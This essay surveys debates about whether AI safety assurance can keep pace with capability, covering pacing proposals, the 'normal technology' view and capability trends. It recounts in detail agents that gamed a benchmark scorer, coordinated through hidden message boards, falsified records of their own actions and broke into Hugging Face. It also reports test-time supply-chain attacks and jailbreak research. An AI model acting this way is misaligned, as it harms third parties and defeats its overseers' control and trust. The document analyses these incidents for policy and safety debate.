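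Choosing the questions would be difficult, because agents may improve at easy ones simply by becoming more capable. The AI Security Institute has asked for collections of realistic alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. It also wants a test of how well AI systems give research advice, with scores that do not simply follow general progress in AI. Even a good result would cover only agents whose answers some human expert could check. Relying on the method for systems beyond every expert would still require a judgement about how far the trend continues.

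## The view that capability must slow down

If AI cannot speed up safety research enough, developers could still narrow the gap by improving their systems more slowly. People who favour this disagree about how far to go. Some want to *pace* development, so that AI keeps improving but people have time to study and secure each new generation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a stated level of capability.

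Others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, want governments to agree on an international halt to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training does not let developers choose exactly what an AI system ends up pursuing. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims could take the resources people need to live, and would have no reason to hold back. It could also prevent anyone from correcting it, so people would not get a second attempt.

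### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei's proposal came two months after agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and data. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents had written and done.

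OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents, and each was supposed to work alone in a closed environment.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system. Late on 8 July, one of them started what became the main message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

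According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a general way of producing correct flags. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

Hundreds of agents divided up this work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to try experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. About 7% of the agents in METR's data falsified part of the record of their own actions, though every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

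The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. They reached private database records and private file collections. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day.

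METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly seeking solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. Only 21 showed an intent to help other agents or the group. No category covered intent to harm Hugging Face.

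The agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have meant manipulating a person. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

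These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report, and METR had agreed with the company to keep to seven questions. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, whose analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The figures for the scale of the incident are therefore more reliable than those for motives. OpenAI has also disclosed that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, neither of which METR's investigation covered.

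The days before the attack may be the best evidence for going more slowly. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused the same internal system to fail, and OpenAI began a security investigation. It paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased an earlier message board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and within a day of that evening's first runs, agents were leaving each other messages again.

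### Amodei's reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The damage was small, but he thinks more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also rejects the idea that this was one company's failure, because other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

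His other reason is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He believes this has drastically sped up progress since about summer 2026. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, capability could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", a stronger claim than METR's evidence supports. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because it did not want to endanger its score. The conditions were also unusual. Many of the tasks were impossible, the main model was not intended for release, and OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber work. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of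 the actions.

However, his argument does not depend on the agents being fanatics. They broke into another company to get a high score, which is an ordinary goal. The incident is weak evidence about how often a released product would do this, but much stronger evidence that a leading developer could lose track for several days of what hundreds of its agents were doing.

### What the extra time is for

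In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, called on developers to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to make later systems safe to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria".

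Today's models do go wrong in the ways that worry researchers, so researchers can study these failures now. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. The extra time would also let the public decide how society should use the technology.

Anthropic's automated experiments support part of this, since researchers could measure ten alignment failures in existing models and reduce all of them. It is less clear whether the lessons will hold for much more capable systems. If they don't, a year spent on today's models will help less than Amodei hopes. His reasoning about 2023 could also justify waiting indefinitely, because next year's models will presumably be more like the dangerous ones than this year's are. A developer who accepts that reasoning needs to say in advance what would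 show that it is time to slow down. Faster progress and the July attack convinced Amodei that it was.

### How far evidence lags behind

A simple model shows why speed matters even if safety research is going well. Suppose researchers need a time T to validate a safety method, meaning to develop it, test it and find out where it fails. By the time they finish, developers have built more capable systems. If capability rises at a rate r, the best validated evidence lags behind the newest systems by

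lag = r × T.

Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year on some index, and validation takes nine months, or 0.75 years. The lag is then 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 points. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long validation takes for safety methods in general.

| Progress per year | Time to validate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 9 months | 10.5 points |
| 28 points | 9 months | 21 points |
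| 7 points | 9 months | 5.25 points |
| 14 points | 4.5 months | 5.25 points |
| 28 points | 4.5 months | 10.5 points |

Halving the rate of progress has the same effect on the lag as halving the time needed for validation. This is why some people who agree about the danger work to slow development while others work to speed up safety research. If AI doubles the speed of both progress and validation, as in the last row, the lag stays the same. Amodei worries that with recursive self-improvement, AI will speed up capability more than validation. That seems plausible where validation involves watching an agent work for weeks or waiting for people to agree on what the results mean.

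The model also distinguishes a pause from a lasting slowdown. If developers stop for nine months while safety research continues, the evidence catches up completely, but if they then resume at 14 points a year, the lag is back to 10.5 points nine months later. A pause would have a lasting benefit only if researchers used it to find faster ways of validating safety methods, or if development resumed at a slower rate.

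A lag of 10.5 points matters when new capabilities create new ways to fail, such as agents finding out how to communicate. The lag is not dangerous in itself, because a method validated on an older model may work just as well on a newer one.

### The three steps so far

Amodei's plan begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

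*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI's pilot gives its four outside assessors less access than employees have.

The comparison with banks has a weakness. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can report a broken promise but cannot punish the company for it. Amodei's later proposals partly meet this objection, since he now wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

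The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper that predates Amodei's essay, describes four versions of such coordination, in which developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the weakest, each developer pauses voluntarily and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, developers agree in advance on when they will pause. In the third, they share one auditor and all pause if any developer's model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

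Competition law is an obstacle to slowdown proposals that rely on agreements between companies. Governments normally forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers usually suffer. Amodei accepts that, for this reason, some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

So far this step has produced more agreement than action. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his essay, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

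In November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

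Anthropic also adopted a small limit on its own pace. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Anthropic is delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

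The lag model gives a rough estimate of what these waits could achieve. If a developer would otherwise produce a new leading model every 120 days, and all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce progress from 14 points a year to about 12.5, and the lag from 10.5 points to 9.4. A 90-day wait would reduce progress to 8 points a year and the lag to 6. The real effects would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. But a wait also lets evaluators examine a model before it has influenced its successor, a benefit the lag does not measure.

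The last step is coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments, above all between the United States and China. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds. Amodei wants the United States to pursue agreement on safety while keeping its controls on advanced chip exports to China.

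The AI Futures Project once described a plan in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation, but now suggests that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. A country can pass a law without anyone else's consent, and its regulators would learn how to check compliance before having to do so abroad. The risk is that rivals continue developing AI without slowing down in the meantime.

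### Rivals, verification and delayed benefits

In an earlier essay, Amodei himself called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable. He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could make them stop. This is still the most common objection to a slowdown, and some people find it decisive.

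He now argues that a lead leaves room for some caution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China. The size of the lead limits how long a slowdown can last. If a country is six months ahead and halves its speed while its rival keeps going at full speed, the lead disappears in a year. It would last longer if export controls slowed the rival, or if the rival had been progressing partly by copying the leader. The argument therefore supports a limited slowdown by one side, but a long one needs the other side's agreement.

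MIRI's more radical reply is that winning a race to superintelligence would be worthless, because the winner could not control what it had built. If so, China's leaders would have the same reason to stop as America's, and neither side would have to trust the other's goodwill. This works only if both governments believe the danger is real. A government that expects to control a superintelligence would still see a large prize in building it first.

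Even governments willing to slow down would need to know whether others were complying, and 1,171 employees of leading AI companies doubt that they could do so today. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement these employees signed in July 2026, warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would make a slowdown possible, but it does not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan.

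A halt may be easier to verify than a slowdown. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for the data centres. To enforce a 14-day wait, by contrast, they would have to know what a company's own researchers were doing with a particular model. But a halt would get harder to verify over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

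METR's investigation gives some idea of the work involved. Although OpenAI cooperated and the investigators looked mainly at one week of activity, they used about $400,000 worth of AI computation and had to rely on a model they considered unreliable for much of the analysis. Inspectors in a country that wanted to hide something would have a far harder time. Permanent access should help, since embedded evaluators can learn how a company works before anything goes wrong.

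A slowdown could also delay medical cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, some people would die during a slowdown who would otherwise have lived.

One reply is that a slowdown need not delay the benefits. Rao (2026) sums this up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead to a public backlash and hasty bans, which might delay medical uses for longer than a planned slowdown would. Hospitals and laboratories could also keep finding uses for existing models while developers held back the next ones.

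The other reply is that delay does sacrifice benefits, but a large enough reduction in risk would justify it. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, unless a catastrophe at the start ended them all, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. It would still not help the people who die in the extra year, and the case for it depends on how much a year of research would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is already tiny, or that more research would not change it, should oppose the delay.

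### Can the proposer keep building?

Anthropic is one of the companies that Amodei wants to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are, and observes that Amodei's concern was not great enough to delay the share sale. Other critics, including the organisers of a November statement from the Center for AI Safety, point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

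Amodei defends his position with what he calls a "race to the top". A company that is careful and successful can attract staff and customers, and its rivals then copy its safety practices to compete. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in it. If other companies would build powerful AI anyway, the danger would remain after Anthropic withdrew, but they would lose this incentive to adopt its safety practices.

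Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's success leads others both to copy its safety practices and to try harder to reach superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can influence the others to some extent without leading. Those concessions weaken the case for staying at the very front, though they do not show that Anthropic should leave the industry.

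A company can be right about a danger it helps create, so none of this settles whether a slowdown is a good idea. But it is relevant to who should set the pace. Amodei and Karpf both want regulation and disagree mostly about how much to trust companies in the meantime.

People who want AI development to stop object instead that slowing down doesn't remove the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to about 50 when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days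 would add only 12 weeks.

Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and an experiment, and he wants the law to go further. But a longer wait would not resolve Häggström's objection, because he and Amodei disagree about what the extra time can achieve. In the lag model, pacing works if T is finite, so that researchers can validate their methods before the systems that need them arrive. If no one knows how to validate a method for superintelligence, or if the first failure would leave no chance to try again, development would have to stop rather than slow down.

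Amodei believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still calls a general halt infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. MIRI thinks the evidence already justifies a halt. Experiments on today's models can show whether particular safety methods keep working as capability grows. If those methods repeatedly failed on the next generation of models, Amodei would have a reason to move towards MIRI's position. Repeated success would strengthen Amodei's position but would not fully answer MIRI, which expects the decisive failure only once a system is powerful enough to resist correction.

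## The view that the gap is described wrongly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who try to make AI models safe are mostly working on the wrong thing. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology because they expect it to change society over decades, as those did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

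Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think safety depends on *power*, the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that could order a hospital's drugs better than any pharmacist has no power over patients until the hospital lets it place the orders. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into keeping it from gaining power in the first place.

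### Why a model cannot be safe by itself

Suppose a criminal wants the password of someone who works at a large company. He asks a model to summarise her public posts, and then to write her a friendly email about a conference she attended. A salesman might make the same requests. Only the criminal's plan makes them an attack, and the model cannot see that plan because he keeps it in his own software. If developers make the model strict enough to refuse him, it will refuse the salesman too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make such a model to trying to build "a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

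Narayanan and Kapoor think it would make matters worse to give the model more context, perhaps by letting it read users' search histories to judge their intentions. Doing so would break *least privilege*, the security rule that people and programs should have access only to what their task requires, and would give thieves a new way to reach private data.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can assure the safety of a general-purpose model in isolation, because whether an email is harmful can depend on who sends it. Supporters of safety cases partly agree, since they tie every claim to a stated setting. But they expect the developer to argue that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think a developer cannot take responsibility for settings it cannot foresee, and would leave more of the work to the organisations that deploy the model.

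Recent tests support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safeguards inside a model fail easily. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks get past a model's refusals on many different requests. In October the institute found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data works well for openly available protein models, but that users may be able to undo its effect with further training. Narayanan and Kapoor still credit such safeguards with reducing harmful outputs and hindering casual criminals.

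Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords, supports the argument better than some other misuses do. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a dangerous virus more contagious, for example, so a model can refuse that request without knowing much about who is asking.

### How slowly capability becomes power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the slow process by which people and firms change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

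Where mistakes can do serious harm, the need for reliability slows adoption further. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because they could not let the cars learn by crashing.

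Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "capability-reliability gap", and they expect it to protect people. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, at least when customers can see who caused an accident. Cruise, which deployed self-driving cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They give social media as a counterexample, because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm and regulators have been slow to act.

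Narayanan and Kapoor cite early adoption figures that fit this account. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release, but they were expensive, and their owners may have used them for more hours.

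In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* noted that even the writer Derek Thompson, who worries far more about AI's risks than its two authors do, found the economy consistent with AI being a normal technology. US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

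None of this shows that unreliability is holding adoption back. Many firms may just not know what to do with AI. The figures for hours of use are more than two years old, and averages hide heavy users such as AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their reassurance does not cover armed forces that adopt AI hastily.

They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested. If AI has no great advantage over people who use AI tools, it should be easier to control.

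Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecasting prediction on the role of chance in politics, which decides so much that trained people may already be close to the best that anyone can do. On persuasion, they stress self-interest. Some tests have only asked people whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. Such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that neither prediction is fully precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for small human weaknesses such as impatience, so either side could dispute a close result.

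### Resilience, with cyber security as the example

*Resilience* is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. While assurance concerns how a particular AI system will behave, resilience concerns everything around that system and is meant to limit the damage no matter which model fails or who misuses it.

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 phishing emails to the staff of a hospital. An email filter stops 98% of them, leaving 200, and protections in the staff's browsers block 90% of those, leaving 20. These defenses work the same way regardless of which model wrote the emails, or whether a model wrote them at all. If one developer trained its model to refuse to write phishing emails, the criminal could use another model.

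But resilience depends on how capable the attackers' models are. If AI makes emails so easy to write that the criminal sends 100,000, the same defences let 200 through. If the emails are also more convincing, so that the filter misses 5% instead of 2%, 500 get through. The hospital has to keep improving its defences to stay as safe as it was.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their May 2026 essay that defenders can do this because they have done it before. Early internet worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, repairing flaws faster and paying people to report new ones. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Fuzzers and other automated tools, which anyone can download, have for years found flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders gained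 from these tools because they could run them on their own systems, which they know better than attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They consider it brittle, because a single leaked model or a cheaper training method could defeat it. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions delay access by only a few months, governments should use that time to work on defences. They want red teams to test schools, hospitals and power grids with AI tools, and they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. ARIA followed similar reasoning when it turned from gatekeepers to secure software.

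In the early years of the internet, attackers were far ahead of defenders for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could upset the balance again, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk.

But defences also spread slowly. A hospital with old software, a small budget and many people to consult may take years to adopt an AI system, and it may take years to improve its security for the same reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", and they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They blame this largely on the US government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking, which requires many agencies to cooperate, and they think the government should get better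 at it. That may be right, but it is a slow remedy if, as they also argue, adversaries can match the newest capabilities within months.

Resilience does not remove the need for assurance, because a hospital still has to know that its defences work. That is usually easier to check than whether a model is safe. The hospital can switch off a server on a quiet Sunday and see whether its staff can restore the records from a backup.

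### Whether alignment is proving easier than expected

Another group of optimists thinks the gap is less frightening than it sounds because models have turned out better than theorists feared. Matthew Barnett made one version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Earlier writers on AI risk often stressed how hard it would be to describe human values to a machine, which might follow an instruction literally with disastrous results. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, without anyone having to write those values down.

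Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that parents and schools usually manage to raise decent people without any access to their brains, while a developer can read and change every number inside a neural network and replay the same situation as often as it likes. Belrose and Pope also expect models to learn human values early, before they are capable enough to be dangerous, because ordinary text is full of those values. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

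Researchers at MIRI replied to Barnett that they had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, but worried that it would not act on that understanding. This distinction has become more important since models began to work as agents. For example, some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 continued after writing that they had gone beyond their task.

Newer models are not reliably better in this respect. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack during one of the institute's tests. These hacking tests invite such behaviour and reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary tasks, such as helping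 someone with a tax return. Barnett's point about understanding has held up well, but the evidence on whether agents act on what they understand is much less encouraging.

Even if alignment were easy, the gap would remain until people had evidence of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on the optimists' argument. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written with forecasters who expect much faster and more dangerous progress, Kapoor (2025) agreed that alignment is unsolved and that safety therefore cannot rest on training alone.

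### Harm that comes before adoption

Slow adoption does not protect people from harm that AI systems cause before they are deployed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development, and that the speed of progress in AI methods is therefore "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. But several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before deployment, while developers and evaluators were testing models.

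The October 2026 statement in which AISI warned that progress had outpaced developers' practices was partly about these earlier risks. The Prime Minister had promised in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely, and AISI's statement set out the practices and controls it considers most urgent. AISI does not want to impose them, but hopes that developers will help to establish best practice, which could later become formal standards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a harder line in November. It identified several gaps in British regulation, including a lack of controls on training and on *internal deployment*, which is a developer's use of its own models before, or without, releasing them publicly.

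Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name any. The companies' own accounts are more specific. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

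Chan also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they have been using the model. A safety case for the public version would then not cover the weeks or months in which the company's staff had been running the model with fewer safeguards and perhaps more access.

Almost none of the obstacles that slow AI adoption elsewhere apply inside an AI company. The staff already know how to use the model and can build it into their work the day it is ready. They don't need approval from a body such as a hospital board, and they don't have to convince outside customers that the model is reliable. They also use the model to build the next one, which is some of the most consequential work there is.

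### How Kapoor and Narayanan can answer

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offer what they call a middle ground between cyber security specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Their earlier work suggests that an AI company running agents needs the same controls as any other organisation that uses AI. The company should give each agent as little access as the task allows, monitor it while it works, and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, people had chosen to run the models without some of these protections.

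The AI Security Institute's experience supports this reply. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its response after its agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted that access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October, less than two months after its August report of the incident, it could resume most of its work. None of this required a breakthrough in alignment, although it is too early to know how well the new controls will work.

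In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about responsibility. They object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention to the agents and away from the managers who decided how to run them. They warn that investigators who study only the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence.

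The reply explains the July incident well, but it gives up part of the original theory. The theory relied on customers' caution to protect people, while the reply relies on a developer's willingness to restrict its own research, which slows the developer down. Some safeguards were off because testers cannot measure how well a model attacks computers if a filter stops it from trying. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing in July. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

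Kapoor has accepted some limits on development itself. The 2025 article on common ground recommends independent audits, a ban on AI controlling critical systems by itself, and government action to prevent *unmonitored* recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants something similar for self-improvement, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. They still disagree about whether anyone should slow down a developer that monitors its models properly.

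### What pattern of harm would favour each side

Some people have already changed their minds, including the economist Joshua Gans. He had argued that society should wait for evidence of real harm before slowing AI down, but after reading METR's investigation of the July attack, he concluded in *It's worse* (2026) that this evidence now existed. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that an attack by agents with their safeguards switched off is poor evidence of what would happen with the safeguards on.

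Later incidents could help decide between the two explanations. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, harm should depend mainly on how organisations use AI. Hospitals and firms with good security should suffer far less than careless ones, even as attackers get better models. Escapes from AI companies should become rare once the companies restrict access and keep their monitoring on, and most of the remaining escapes should happen at companies that do this badly.

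If Kapoor and Narayanan's critics are right, harm should rise with the capability of the newest models, whether or not many people use them. Well-defended organisations would begin to suffer as badly as the rest, and serious escapes would happen at careful developers as well as careless ones. Researchers could test this by giving each new model the same tasks under the same controls and counting how often it escapes. AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks are a step towards this, but they measure how often a model attempts an attack, not whether good controls would stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan would find it much harder to blame bad management for a damaging escape if the developer had limited its agents' access and was monitoring them as they worked.

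## Is the gap widening?

The five views lead to different expectations about the next few years. People who want a slowdown expect the gap to widen, because AI already speeds up model development and they doubt that it speeds up validating safety methods as much. Researchers who want AI to do safety work expect better models to help produce better safeguards, so the gap could hold steady or shrink. Supporters of safety cases have less reason to expect a single trend, because they think assurance improves where developers work at it and drops suddenly when a model becomes able to do something its safety case assumed it could not. Advocates of formal guarantees expect test results to become less useful as models become harder to test, but expect proofs about software to stay useful. Kapoor and Narayanan expect benchmark scores to improve faster than reliability, and think the unreliability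 will stop people from handing over important work too soon.

Researchers have much better records of capability than of assurance.

### How fast capability is rising

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Among models that answer without first reasoning step by step, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

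Extending that line to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that week, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. A single score at the top of the range is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

An overall index can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points. Each harm requires particular skills, which may improve faster or slower than the average.

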